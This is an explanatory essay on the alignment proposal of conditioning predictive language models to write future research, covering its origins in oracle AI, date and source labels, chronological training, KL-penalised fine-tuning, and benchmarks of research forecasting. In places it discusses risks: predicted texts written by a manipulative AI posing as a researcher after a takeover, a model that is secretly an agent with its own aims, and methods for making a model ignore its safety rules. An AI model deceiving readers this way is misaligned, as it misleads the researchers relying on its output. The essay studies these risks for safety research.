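# Asking Predictive AI Models for Future Research, and Whether It Is Safe

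## What does it mean to ask a predictive model for future research?

A language model is a computer program trained on very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. Given the opening of a scientific paper, it outputs likely next sentences. Some AI safety researchers have proposed giving the model the heading of a piece of research that nobody has written yet and reading the continuation. Most of them have had in mind research on the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend.

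The alignment researcher who posts as johnswentworth described the simplest version of this idea in 2022. A user types in the heading of a johnswentworth post from 2050, and the model writes the post. If this works, the post contains some of what he would have worked out by then, and the user gets it without waiting 28 years. Whether it works depends on what exactly the model is estimating when it writes the post.

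### Tokens, cameras and hidden states

The model is trained on one narrow task, predicting the next token in a text. A token is a piece of text about as long as a short word. At each position, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that did. To generate text, software draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Multiplying the probability of each token given the tokens before it gives the probability of the whole passage, so the model also assigns probabilities to entire documents.

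Predicting text well seems to require knowing a good deal about the world, even though nothing in this procedure refers to it. *Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) gives the example of a recorded conversation, where a model may have to reproduce some of the speaker's thinking to predict the next remark accurately. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), the main reference on the proposal, argues that a capable model needs some picture of the rest of the world as well as the author, because what people write depends on their surroundings. That picture is more detailed close to the author and less detailed far away, where more detail adds little accuracy.

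They call such a system a predictive model, meaning that its outputs are its best estimate of what would be observed, given what it has been shown. They offer this as one hypothesis among several. The same training might instead produce a loose collection of heuristics, or an agent with its own aims that predicts well only while doing so serves them. The proposal depends on the predictive hypothesis being correct.

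The central analogy is a camera. It comes from earlier work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, in which a model predicts what a security camera in a vault will show. The wall behind the camera and a thief in the corridor are out of the camera's view. A good predictor must still estimate these hidden states, because anything out of view may later come into view or interfere with the camera. For a language model, the camera is the entire process that turns the world into training data. Somebody writes something and puts it online, a crawler collects it, a filter keeps it, and software cuts it into tokens. Even the date of a text is a hidden state, which the model has to estimate from clues.

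The camera limits what a user can ask for, because the model has no access to anything that could not have reached its data. The footage can also be misleading. If the thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, the footage looks the same as it would if the diamond were still there.

### Conditioning on an observation

In this picture, a prompt works as evidence. Conditioning a model means restricting its predictions to cases where a given observation holds. Prompting is the usual way to do this, but further training can do it too.

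Suppose the prompt contains a notice that a researcher has started a project, followed by the title page of her report one year later. To fill in the report, the model has to estimate what happened during the year: which experiments she ran, which of them failed, whether she changed the question halfway through. The user supplies none of this. Write *o* for the observation in the prompt, *h* for one possible hidden history and *y* for the text of the report. An ideal predictor would then compute

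P(*y* | *o*) = Σ P(*y* | *h*, *o*) × P(*h* | *o*), summed over all histories *h*,

where P(*h* | *o*) is proportional to P(*o* | *h*) × P(*h*). Each history gets a weight according to how probable it was to begin with and how well it accounts for the observation, and the prediction averages over the reports those histories would lead to. A real network need not carry out this sum. The formula gives the standard that its answers approach as it improves.

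A predictive model can also infer earlier events from later ones. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, treasure that someone will dig up in Toronto tomorrow is very probably in the ground there today. Similarly, a title page announcing that a project succeeded leads the model to give more probability to histories in which the researcher had a good idea early on. Most of the method's appeal is that the user can describe the end of a piece of work and have the model estimate the work itself.

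But *o* must be something that the camera can record. Hubinger and colleagues call this an observation conditional, which specifies what would be seen and leaves open what is true. A user can prompt the model with a report that researchers have solved the alignment problem, but can't condition it on the fact that they have solved it, because the data only contains writing about the fact.

How much this matters depends on how rare true reports are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to somebody finding and publishing a genuine solution this year, and 1 in 50 to somebody publishing a paper that falsely claims one. If asked to continue a paper that claims a solution, an accurate model should then write a genuine one only about one time in twenty. The user can add observations to the prompt, such as that a panel of respected reviewers endorsed the paper.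 If the panel would endorse every genuine solution and only one in a hundred false claims, the share of genuine solutions rises to about five in six. The other sixth are false claims that fooled the panel, and nothing in the prompt distinguishes them from genuine solutions.

Hubinger and colleagues directly asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, for a solution to AI alignment by giving it the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model wrote that, unfortunately, there was no single solution, which is a reasonable prediction of what a paper with that title would contain. They then changed the heading to announce a technical report from ARC, the Alignment Research Center, and the model wrote an introduction promising a full solution and a comprehensive approach. These were first attempts. Elicitation means getting a model to use an ability or reveal knowledge that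 it already has. The new heading elicited a more ambitious document, but they could not tell from the output whether it was also the model's best attempt at a solution.

### Predicting research, simulating researchers, doing research

People discussing the proposal often conflate three things with different risks: predicting what researchers would write, simulating the researchers at work, and having a machine do the research.

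Fully simulating a researcher would require something like a mind upload, a working copy of the researcher's mind. johnswentworth imagines such copies running for a long time in a stable, research-friendly environment, where whoever runs the simulation can keep out hostile AI systems. Prompting a model for a post from 2050 doesn't offer this protection, because the model predicts what would appear under that heading in the world as it is likely to go. If that world probably contains an AI takeover, the most likely author may be an AI posing as the researcher. johnswentworth thinks prompting alone cannot supply the sheltered environment, because a prompt selects among texts to which the model already gives some probability, and simulating a truly different world would require changing the model's internals.

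Adam Jermyn (2022), in *Conditioning Generative Models*, was more hopeful about describing the sheltered world in the prompt. His "Patient Research" prompt describes a world where humanity banned research into machine learning capabilities in the year 2000 and then spent 2% of its GDP on the alignment problem for two thousand years. In the year 4000, researchers produce a textbook with proofs, others spend a century checking it, and the prompt ends where the text of the book begins. Jermyn assumes a model that stays accurate whatever the prompt describes, and he admits that his argument relies heavily on this assumption. For existing models, johnswentworth's doubt seems the safer starting point, because such a strange history is very far from anything in the training data.

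The vocabulary is confusing because many writers call language models themselves "simulators". Bereska and Gavves state the hypothesis behind this term, which is that a model trained to predict text will, if optimized strongly enough, simulate the causal processes that create the text. One reader of Jermyn's post objected that a model can predict without simulating. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's folded shape without simulating the folding process. If research allows similar shortcuts, a model could reach a result without simulating years of work, but if it does not, a model that skips the work may produce something that only looks like a result.

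An agent that does research chooses its steps to reach a goal, such as a proof or a successful experiment, but a predictive model does not choose its outputs this way. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022) illustrates the difference with a request for a great many paperclips. A predictor would describe somebody going to a shop to buy them, because that is how a person would probably get them, while a system optimizing for paperclips would look for whatever yields the most. Hubinger and colleagues add that a pure predictor makes each output the best prediction available at that point and does not choose early outputs to make later ones easier. It would therefore have no reason to turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions.

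The distinction between predictors and agents is less clear in practice. A predictor can predict an agent's behavior, as when it continues a speech by someone who wants to persuade an audience. After the initial text-prediction stage, developers also post-train their models, often by rewarding outputs that people prefer. Bereska and Gavves describe this kind of reinforcement learning as building an agent on top of the predictor.

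### The case for trying

"What if we just simulate a bunch of alignment researchers" is, in johnswentworth's words, a dumb idea, but easily the best of the dumb ideas. He argues that imitating human writing is a simple training objective, and that a system that does it well is about as well-intentioned as the people it imitates. Here those people are the researchers who would have worked on the problem anyway, so the system should do no worse than they would have. It may do better, because a computer can generate the text of years of research in less time than the researchers would need to write it.

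Hubinger and colleagues describe a further advantage, drawn from work by Lucassen and others. Predicted researchers only have to find a solution and write it down, while real researchers also have to get it adopted in time. A user could condition the model on a nuclear war that leaves a few alignment researchers alive and working, and read their findings in the present even though those findings might help nobody in that future.

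*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (2022) judged that the models of that year were very unlikely to produce a manipulative prediction, and argued that people should accept some of that risk to reduce larger ones, such as running out of time.

The claim that the output would be "no worse than the researchers" holds only if the predicted author really is the researcher and the prediction is good. A poor imitation of an excellent researcher can be fluent and wrong. Useful posts are also the hardest to predict, because they contain what nobody has yet figured out, which takes the model well outside the writing it was trained on. johnswentworth notes that he might turn into one of those old researchers who repeat themselves for decades, in which case the model could easily predict his posts from 2050 but nobody would need them. He advises starting with dates not very far ahead and reading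 each output before asking for more.

### From oracles to predictive models

The proposal grew out of an older one, the "Oracle AI", which acts in the world only by answering questions. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that even so narrow a design presents considerable challenges, since answers can influence the people who read them. In 2019 Stuart Armstrong announced a *Contest* with $1,000 in prizes for questions that would be both safe and useful to ask such a system. One entrant, Wei Dai, suggested having it predict the best posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical alignment work, over some future period. The oracle would be rewarded according to how closely its predictions resembled the posts that readers actually ranked highest. Another participant soon asked what would happen if an AI had written some of those posts to manipulate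 the reader. In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020), Armstrong announced that Wei Dai had won the prize in this category, and observed that the best entries had the oracle report what humans would have achieved had they done the work themselves.

Oracles were hypothetical, but by 2022 language models wrote well enough for Jermyn and others to recast the idea in terms of conditioning. Their forum posts led to a January 2023 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, who ask what anyone could safely do with a powerful predictive model without being able to read out its latent knowledge, meaning what it represents internally about the world, whether or not that appears in its outputs. They propose having the model predict humans doing difficult work in the absence of AIs. They argue that careful conditioning is the safest way then known to get human-level or "slightly superhuman" abilities out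 of language models and similar systems.

"Slightly superhuman" here means roughly up to the level of what a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. Beyond that limit, no human could plausibly have written the text, and the method rules out predicting AI authors. The paper therefore offers no alignment solution that keeps working as models grow stronger. The hope is that research elicited below the limit would help people align the models above it.

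This claim dates from 2023 and compared the approach only with the alternatives then known. It applied to models that got the vast majority of their training compute from text prediction, and Hubinger and colleagues called it highly uncertain whether reinforcement learning left the predictor intact even in those models. Post-training has not become easier to set aside since. *AI Safety* (2026) contrasts current frontier models with a proposed system, Scientist AI, whose training never rewards predictions for the effects they have after deployment. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) had already presented Scientist AI as a deliberately non-agentic alternative to AI agents. Scientist AI keeps the idea of a predictor without goals but uses it to estimate the benefits and harms of an action before another system carries it out. Its Predictor therefore has to assess whether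 a product is actually safe, whereas the 2023 method only requires a model to predict what people would write.

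## How can a model be made to predict real research and not an imitation of it?

A predictive model returns text that is likely to follow a heading, which is usually not the best text that could follow it. Since most papers that claim to solve a famous open problem are wrong, a model asked for such a paper will tend to write a wrong one, even if it could write a correct one. To get real research, a user has to find a condition under which good research is the likely continuation.

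In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues made an early attempt to elicit real research from GPT-3.5 by adding "ARC Technical Report" to the title in the prompt. They ran the prompt with and without these words at temperature zero, a setting that always picks the most probable next token, so each sample is roughly the text the model rated most likely. The sample from the ARC version is only an introduction, which refers to a full solution to come but doesn't give one. GPT-3.5 may have been unable to do better, or it may have been able to work out some narrow part of the problem but produced general remarks because reports usually open with them. The text would be the same in both cases, so it can't show whether this was the model's best attempt.

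OpenAI also post-trained this version, text-davinci-003, on human preferences, which may have affected the answers as much as the title did. The purely pre-trained version mostly repeated itself at temperature zero. An earlier draft of the paper had a third example, with a future date in place of the ARC label, but Hubinger and colleagues removed it after further tests left them unsure whether the date had any real effect. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so these samples are mainly of historical interest. The doubt about dates matters more, because the simplest version of the proposal asks for a post from 2050.

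### Real futures and counterfactual presents

Every document in a model's training data existed when its developers collected it, even those with later dates, such as science fiction and imagined news reports. A prompt dated 2050 could mean that the data collection reached 2050, or that somebody in the present wrote the text and put that date on it. All the future-dated examples the model has seen support the second explanation. A model that follows them predicts a counterfactual present, an imagined version of today in which the requested text already exists, and writes what a present-day author would write under that date.

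Hubinger and colleagues guessed that the models of their time mostly did this, but thought it was hard to confirm without tools for reading a model's internals. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for the real present even when they told it to write from a later year. They also gave text-davinci-002, a slightly older model, excerpts from newspaper articles and asked whether each was authentic. It often accepted an article dated before 2022 and rejected the same article with a later date, even when nothing else in the text pointed to a particular year.

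But the answers were inconsistent. The model could reject an article dated 2050 and accept it again when the date was 2100. It accepted a report of Democratic midterm gains in odd-numbered years, when there are no midterms, and a report of snow in New York in July. A model that misses such cues is bad at judging authenticity in general, so its answers about future dates are weak evidence. Hubinger and colleagues only "weakly" concluded that GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction.

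*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) gives firmer evidence on a narrower question, which year a model treats as the present. It measured this in two ways, by asking the model for the current year and by giving it the words "In [year] there" and checking whether a past-tense verb or a present or future one was more probable next. The year at which the tense switches is the one the model implicitly treats as the present. Across 13 models without post-training, that year fell within 10 months of the end of the training data on average.

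They then told a small model, in its instructions, that the current year was some other year between 1900 and 2250. After fine-tuning with a sentence of this kind, the model named the new year correctly for 94.6% of 351 target years, but its tense switched at the right year for only 1.7%. The switch always fell between 2019 and 2030. Of the other models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B did best. It named every target year correctly and moved its tenses for 53.3% of them. Fine-tuning on data with all the years shifted brought the tenses to exactly the target year in one case out of eight. Direct edits to the model's weights moved the tenses to within six years of every target, but the model still gave the current year as 2022 or 2023 when asked.

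Choosing a verb is a very different task from writing a paper, and these prompts only stated the year. A long prompt that described the events of the 2040s in detail might have more effect. But a model can repeat a date correctly while much of its language still reflects the end of its training data, so putting "2050" at the top of a page is probably not enough.

Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, is an extreme example because its training text all dates from before 1931, apart from some leaks. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, the model describes 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels. That could be a real forecast from 1930 or an imitation of how people in 1930 wrote about the future, and the two would look much the same.

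For some purposes, it may be enough to have the model predict research from a counterfactual present. Hubinger and colleagues do not choose between the present and the future, partly because a real prediction of the future may include the writings of dangerous AI systems. But a model confined to the present can only produce work that somebody could plausibly have produced by now. If the user asks for more advanced work, unwelcome explanations for the text become more probable, including that an AI wrote it. One suggestion is to filter out training data that makes the desired condition look implausible. This fails if the model learns to predict the filter, because it then treats the missing material as existing but left out.

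### Training in time order

Ordinary pre-training shuffles documents from different years, so the model may see a 2020 article before one from 2015. Hubinger and colleagues suggest sorting them by date instead. Throughout training, the model would then predict documents written later than the ones it had already seen, so predicting next month's papers would be the same kind of task.

Researchers have since built models of roughly this kind, mostly to remove lookahead bias, in which a model appears to predict an outcome that its training text already described. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) trains a model on text up to December 1999, then continues training on later text in steps. Nearly all the resulting models scored higher than the older models BERT and GPT-2 on tests of language understanding, so training in date order need not ruin a model of this size. *Wieszcz-XIX*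 (2026), a paper on Polish models with historical cutoffs, describes a different approach, TiMaGPT, a series of twelve small models. The developers trained each one from scratch on text from before its own cutoff year, which ranged from 2011 to 2022.

A cutoff guarantees that a model hasn't read the answer, but it doesn't train the model to predict what comes next. *TiMoE* (Faro, Fan and colleagues, 2025), for example, combines separate models, each trained on a two-year slice of text from 2013 to 2024, and switches off every model whose slice ends after the date of the question. This reduced errors from future knowledge by up to 15%. For a question dated 2030, however, all the models stay on, and none has read anything later than 2024. *Future Language Modeling from Temporal Document History* (Li and Flanigan, 2024) addresses forecasting more directly. It defines the task as modeling the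 probability of future texts given a dated history of earlier ones, and its models did better at this than strong language models that don't account for time.

The length of the jump is harder to fix. If the sorted data runs continuously, each new document is only slightly later than the last, and the model trains on very short forecasts. If the developers leave large gaps, the model has few jumps to train on. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that short predictions might be chained to reach further ahead, but see no strong reason to expect a model to make the long jump on its own. Chaining would also carry any early mistake into every later prediction.

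Models with early training cutoffs can show how predictions worsen as events get further past the cutoff. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) measured the model's surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events, where a lower probability for the text means greater surprise. Surprise rose after the 1930 cutoff, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found the same general rise for their own model, TypewriterLM, using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. For a modern model, Llama-3.1-8B, surprise was about the same across all periods. Some of the rise may come from unfamiliar words rather than unforeseen events, so surprise is only a rough measure of foresight. Levine and colleagues also propose testing whether such a model could arrive at later inventions,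 such as the helicopter or Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, which would be much closer to predicting research.

Sorting depends on correct dates, and old documents often contain newer text. Scanned books contain library stamps, catalog entries and modern editors' introductions. An earlier version of talkie learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the current one learned some details of the Second World War and the United Nations, despite a filter meant to catch such leaks. Post-training can add more leaks if modern models write the examples or grade the answers. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this by building the example answers only from words in the historical source text and a short list of grammatical words. Such leaks would make a model look better at forecasting research than it is.

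### Labels for date and source

Another remedy is to label each training document with its date and web address, which works with the documents in any order. Hubinger and colleagues describe placing these labels at random points in the text, so that the model learns both to use them and to guess them from the content. A user could then ask for a text labeled with a future date and the address of the Alignment Forum. An author can write "2050" in a document at any time, but the labels come from the people who collected the training data. If the labels have always been accurate, a future label is better evidence of a future document than a date in the text.

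Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend that developers commit to using only genuine labels in training and make this commitment as obvious to the model as possible. A false label used later in a prompt should do no harm if the model predicts only what its training data would contain. But if the model predicts any stream of text that resembles that data, it may learn that labels in prompts are often false.

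Labeling training documents by year does not guarantee that a model's predictions will fit the year. In *A Model of the Language Process*, Duderstadt and Helm (2026) trained the Temporal Language Model, or TLM-1, which fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. They put a special year token in front of every document in a large collection of American English from 1990 to 2019. Given "President [blank] made a speech today", TLM-1 filled in Obama for every year.

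The model did connect presidents with years, but an older preference for Obama drowned out the connection. To recover it, Duderstadt and Helm used Bayes' rule:

P(name | sentence, year) = P(year | name, sentence) / P(year | sentence) × P(name | sentence).

The last factor is the probability of the name without regard to the year, and it caused the bias. The answers followed the presidents' terms in office once this factor was replaced with equal probabilities for the four leading names and the model estimated the year from the completed sentence. So a model may have learned what a date implies and still ignore the date when asked directly. This correction needs a short list of candidate answers, which is easy to write for presidents but not available to someone asking for research that does not exist yet.

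TLM-1 also has a token for each of 30 years, but none for 2020 or later. Writing dates in ordinary digits avoids this problem, but the model will still have seen no documents labeled with later years. Duderstadt and Helm found that the internal representations of the 30 years lie along a curve in chronological order. A model might therefore be able to extend the pattern past its last year, although they did not test that.

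*Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) shows that a year label helps prediction much less when training runs in chronological order than when the data is shuffled. In shuffled data, the model can use the label to work out which version of a changing fact applies. In a stretch of data entirely from 2015, every label is the same, so the model can learn little from it. A developer who wants to combine labels with chronological training would need to mix enough years together for the labels to be useful, while keeping the data in roughly chronological order.

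### More observations

Even a correctly dated text can be a joke, a parody or the work of somebody who is sincerely wrong. Hubinger and colleagues note that "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" could be serious or an April Fools' post. They suggest adding observations to the prompt that would be unlikely if the text were a joke. The prompt could show the book online for several days but not on April 1, along with detailed technical reviews, news coverage and cryptographically signed statements from researchers.

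Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models* applies the idea to the author. A prompt may introduce "Alice, the world's best alignment researcher", but the model could predict a confused Alice who only thinks she is. Jermyn proposes including 132 theorems with her correct proofs, which makes real mathematical ability much more likely. But if the user can only include proofs that people already have, Alice doesn't have to be better than existing mathematicians. So Jermyn suggests a stronger prompt in which she has solved 47 open problems, and three proof-checking programs and seven respected researchers have confirmed her solutions. The user can write this prompt without knowing the solutions.

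This creates a new weakness, because the user now relies on a report of checks that nobody outside the prediction has seen, and someone in the predicted world could have faked them. Jermyn proposes asking Alice for some of the proofs before anything else and checking them in the real world. This tests her mathematics well, but it tests her alignment research only as far as the two abilities are correlated, because a good mathematician can still start from bad assumptions about AI.

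Additional endorsements also help less than they seem to if they share a source. Ten reviewers who all trust the same faulty lemma are little better than one. A long list of improbable events makes the whole prompt improbable, which leaves room for explanations the user did not intend. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a video that slightly violates the laws of physics, which a model might continue as an animated film. They suggest conditioning on a second AI's report that a video shows the desired thing, rather than on the video itself, so the user doesn't have to invent details that might contradict each other.

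### Prompts that look like prompts

The internet contains many prompts written for language models, so a model can learn what they look like. Suppose a user gives a model the opening pages of a textbook full of extraordinary results. If those pages look more like an attempt to extract a prediction than like a textbook, the most probable explanation may be that they are a prompt. An accurate continuation may then be more of the prompt instead of the research the user wanted.

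One approach is to make prompts indistinguishable from real documents. A separate model could reject prompts that look artificial, and labels for date and source would also help. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this can work against a very capable model, because some things are easy to check but hard to produce. For example, RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two primes. Anyone can check a proposed pair of factors by multiplying them, but a user who needs a page from a future in which somebody has found the factors can't write them in. The user could leave them out for the model to fill in, but the absence of exactly the details that are hard to fake may itself be evidence that the prompt is artificial.

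The other response accepts that the model can recognize a prompt and relies on how the model continues it. The model could predict what the person who wrote the prompt would type next, or what would follow if the described document really existed. Both are consistent with training on text prediction. Hubinger and colleagues consider the second quite plausible but uncertain, and think it depends on what the model treats as its camera. Even a model with the right camera might treat the text as part of an online collection of prompts, because its training data includes such collections. Developers could remove them from the data, or the user could add evidence that the page comes from somewhere else.

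A similar problem arises when a model recognizes its own writing. Partway through a long report, the model is mostly continuing its own output. If it treats itself as the author, almost anything it writes counts as a correct prediction, so accuracy no longer constrains the answer. This might not happen if the model is better at producing realistic text than at spotting its own, but Hubinger and colleagues expect spotting to be easier in general. They think AI companies will have to deal with both kinds of recognition anyway, because a model that only extends prompts or predicts itself is of little use to customers.

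### Conditioning by training

If the evidence a model should condition on is too long for a prompt, developers can fine-tune the model on it. This works much like further pre-training as long as the new documents resemble the pre-training data. Other conditions are easier to recognize than to write down, such as "a paper that experts judge useful" when the user has no such paper to show the model. Developers can set these conditions with reinforcement learning, because they only have to score finished texts.

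Plain reinforcement learning has an obvious defect here. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that if one text has the highest score, the best possible policy is to produce that text every time. The variety of the original predictions disappears. Developers commonly prevent this by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the original model. The quantity to maximize becomes

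*J*(π) = E[*r*(*x*)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here *x* is a complete text, π₀(*x*) is its probability under the original model, and π(*x*) is its probability under the model in training. The reward *r*(*x*) is the text's score, and E[*r*(*x*)] is the average score of texts drawn from π. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(*x*)/π₀(*x*)) over the same texts. It is zero when the two models give every text the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. The positive number β sets the weight of the KL penalty.

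The best possible π is then

π∗(*x*) = π₀(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*)/β) / *Z*,

where exp is the exponential function and *Z* is the sum of the numerators over all texts, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Solving the second formula for *r*(*x*) and putting the result into the first gives *J*(π) = β log *Z* − β × KL(π ‖ π∗). The term β log *Z* is the same for every π, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π∗.

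This has the form of a Bayesian update. The original model is the prior, exp(*r*(*x*)/β) acts as the evidence, and π∗ is the posterior. Suppose only two documents can follow a heading: a general survey of the problem, with probability 0.95, and a report that works through one specific proposal, with probability 0.05. The raters score the survey 0 and the report 3. With β = 1, the survey keeps its weight of 0.95, while the report's becomes 0.05 × e³, or about 1.00. Dividing by the total of 1.95 gives the report a probability of about 51%. The reward has the same effect as evidence favoring the report by 20 to 1. With a stronger penalty, β = 3, the report's probability is only about 13%, and with β = 0.5 it is about 96%.

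If the reward is 1 for a text that passes some test and 0 for one that fails, a very small β comes close to ordinary conditioning. Nearly all the probability goes to texts that pass, in their original proportions. Generating many texts and discarding the failures gives the same result without any training, but it takes a lot of computation when few texts pass. If the penalty is removed entirely, training need not preserve the original proportions, because any mixture of passing texts scores equally well, including the same text every time.

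The formula describes the best possible result, and actual training may fall well short of it or produce a model that is no longer a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues cite experiments by Gao and others in which using an explicit penalty instead of stopping training early raised the score from the learned reward model but not the true reward. It is also unclear what condition a broad score corresponds to. Rewarding "helpful" answers might select texts by a helpful author or by one pretending to be helpful, since both would score well.

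For research, the score is the weakest part. Korbak and colleagues cite two studies of ordinary text in which pairs of annotators agreed on 68% and 72% of comparisons, and papers that nobody has yet understood should be harder to judge. If a model gives false solutions 20 times the probability of genuine ones and raters score both kinds equally, the formula leaves the ratio at 20 to 1 for every β. If raters score the false ones one point higher, the ratio rises to about 148 to 1 at β = 0.5.

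## How well do current models forecast research?

Forecasting research can mean predicting which ideas people will work on next, predicting which of two proposed ideas will do better in an experiment, or writing out a result that nobody has obtained yet. Asking a model for a solution to the alignment problem requires the third ability. Most published scores measure the first two, because later papers and experiments make those forecasts easier to grade.

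### Which ideas researchers will pursue

*PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) builds seven forecasting tasks from 98,000 AI papers posted between October 2023 and September 2025. The tasks range from predicting a researcher's next co-authors to predicting how many citations a paper will get. In the task closest to the proposal, a model reads the titles and abstracts of the earlier papers that most influenced a real paper, usually two or three, then writes a title and abstract for the paper that built on them. GPT-5 grades how similar the result is to the real abstract, from 1 to 10. In a comparison with 250 expert rankings, this kind of grading agreed with the experts almost as well as the experts agreed with each other.

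| Text that GPT-5 compared with the real abstract | Average score |
|---|---|
| Another paper from the same subject category | 1.27 |
| One of the influential papers, copied unchanged | 4.31 |
| Abstract by GPT-4o | 4.71 |
| Abstract by Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.04 |
| Abstract by GPT-5.2 | 5.60 |
| Abstract by GPT-5 | 5.64 |
| Abstract by GPT-5 with tools for searching earlier papers | 5.86 |
| Paraphrase of the real abstract | 10.00 |

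Copying an influential paper, which involves no forecasting, scores 4.31 out of 10. GPT-5 scored 5.64, only 1.33 points higher. Two smaller models that Ajith and colleagues fine-tuned for the task scored about 4.0, slightly worse than copying. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 date from late 2025, and newer models may do better, although GPT-5.2 did not improve on GPT-5.

The list of influential papers also reveals much of the answer, since it comes from the finished paper. In another of the seven tasks, a system gets only the authors and the earlier literature, and has to rank earlier papers by how likely the authors are to build on them. If the real paper has three main influences, the score is the share of them that appear in the system's top three. The best systems scored 6% to 7%. Without the list, a model would probably write abstracts much less like the real ones.

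Forecasts for whole topics were also weak, though Ajith and colleagues tried only simple statistical methods on them. Across 202 topics, the best method accounted for 17% of the variation in how each topic's share of papers changed from year to year, compared with 15% for extending a straight line through the past counts.

A model might fail to guess one particular paper and still predict a field's general direction well. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict that direction with a benchmark, IdeaForecastBench. It covers 52 machine-learning topics at 12 monthly cutoffs from July 2024 to June 2025, for a total of 624 episodes. In each episode, a model sees earlier papers on the topic and proposes up to five ranked ideas. Software then finds the ten most similar papers from roughly the next three to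 four months, and GPT-4.1-mini judges whether any of them match. It scores the overlap in problem, method and specific idea from 0 to 3 each. A match needs at least 5 of the 6 points for problem and method combined, and at least 2 for the specific idea.

At least one of GPT-4.1's ideas matched a later paper in 49% of episodes when it worked directly from up to 20 recent abstracts, and in 76% when it first condensed a larger set of recent papers into one paragraph and forecast from that. With the same method, Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, reached 95%, while the newer Qwen3.5-9B reached 53%.

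Li and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-14B's ideas were broader than GPT-4.1's, which may explain its lead. It would be surprising if it understood machine learning so much better. They had GPT-4.1-mini rate a sample of forecasts for generality, from 0 to 12, without seeing any later papers. The ideas from GPT-4.1's summaries averaged 3.6, and those from Qwen2.5-14B's averaged 6.5. Across the whole sample, the most general forecasts matched a later paper 41% of the time and the most specific ones 21%. An episode has 313 later papers on average, so a vague idea has many chances to match. But Qwen2.5-14B kept nearly all of its lead when Li and colleagues made the matching rule stricter, and they do not claim to know how much of the lead comes from breadth.

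They are also cautious about the automated judge. In an earlier version of the experiment, eight people judged whether ideas matched papers, and their agreement was only 0.135 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If people can't agree on what counts as a match, it is hard to tell whether a model's judgments are correct. An obvious next step from last month's work also counts as much as an original idea. A hit rate of 95% therefore mostly shows that some later paper resembled one of five guesses.

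Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, trained models to write research proposals that resemble later papers. They turned 2024 conference papers into proposals and fine-tuned models to write such proposals from a research question and a few earlier papers. They then scored new proposals by their similarity to the closest match among 2025 papers. Training raised Qwen2.5-14B's score from 63.0 to 69.7. Expert graduate students compared 60 of its proposals with proposals derived from real papers on the same questions. They preferred each kind 25 times, with ten ties.

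However, the research questions themselves came from the 2025 papers. Wang and colleagues told a language model to leave the key ideas out of each question, but the untrained Qwen2.5-14B still scored 62.6 from the question alone, compared with 51.3 from the earlier papers alone. Most of the resemblance therefore came from being given the question, and knowing what to ask is often the hard part of research. Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent implement two of the proposals. One, a prompting method, improved accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by 4.17%, and the other, a way of merging models, also beat its baselines. Predicted proposals can therefore work, but two examples are too few to show how often.

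### Which of two ideas will work

A popular idea can still fail when someone tries it, so other studies test whether models can predict outcomes. BrainBench, an early neuroscience benchmark from 2024, gave neuroscientists and language models two versions of an abstract, one with altered results. The models picked the original more often than the neuroscientists did.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) similarly tested whether language models could predict the results of AI research. They collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers (for example, two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules) and recorded which method won on more benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool that searches and summarizes earlier papers. This system picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.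 Without the fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52% even with the search tool, and other leading models of the time scored about the same.

Wen and colleagues showed the model every pair of ideas in both orders and counted its answer only if it chose the same idea both times. A model that flipped a coin each time would score 25% under this scoring. The untrained models may therefore have had some skill, partly hidden by a tendency to prefer whichever idea came first or second, although the paper describes 52% as no better than guessing.

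Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing as a human baseline and had five of them judge each of 45 pairs. The system got 29 pairs right (64.4%), and the researchers' majority vote got 22 (48.9%). Counting only the best researcher on each topic, chosen with hindsight, raised the human score to 27 (60.0%). This is good evidence that experts find the task hard, but 45 pairs are too few to show how large the system's lead is.

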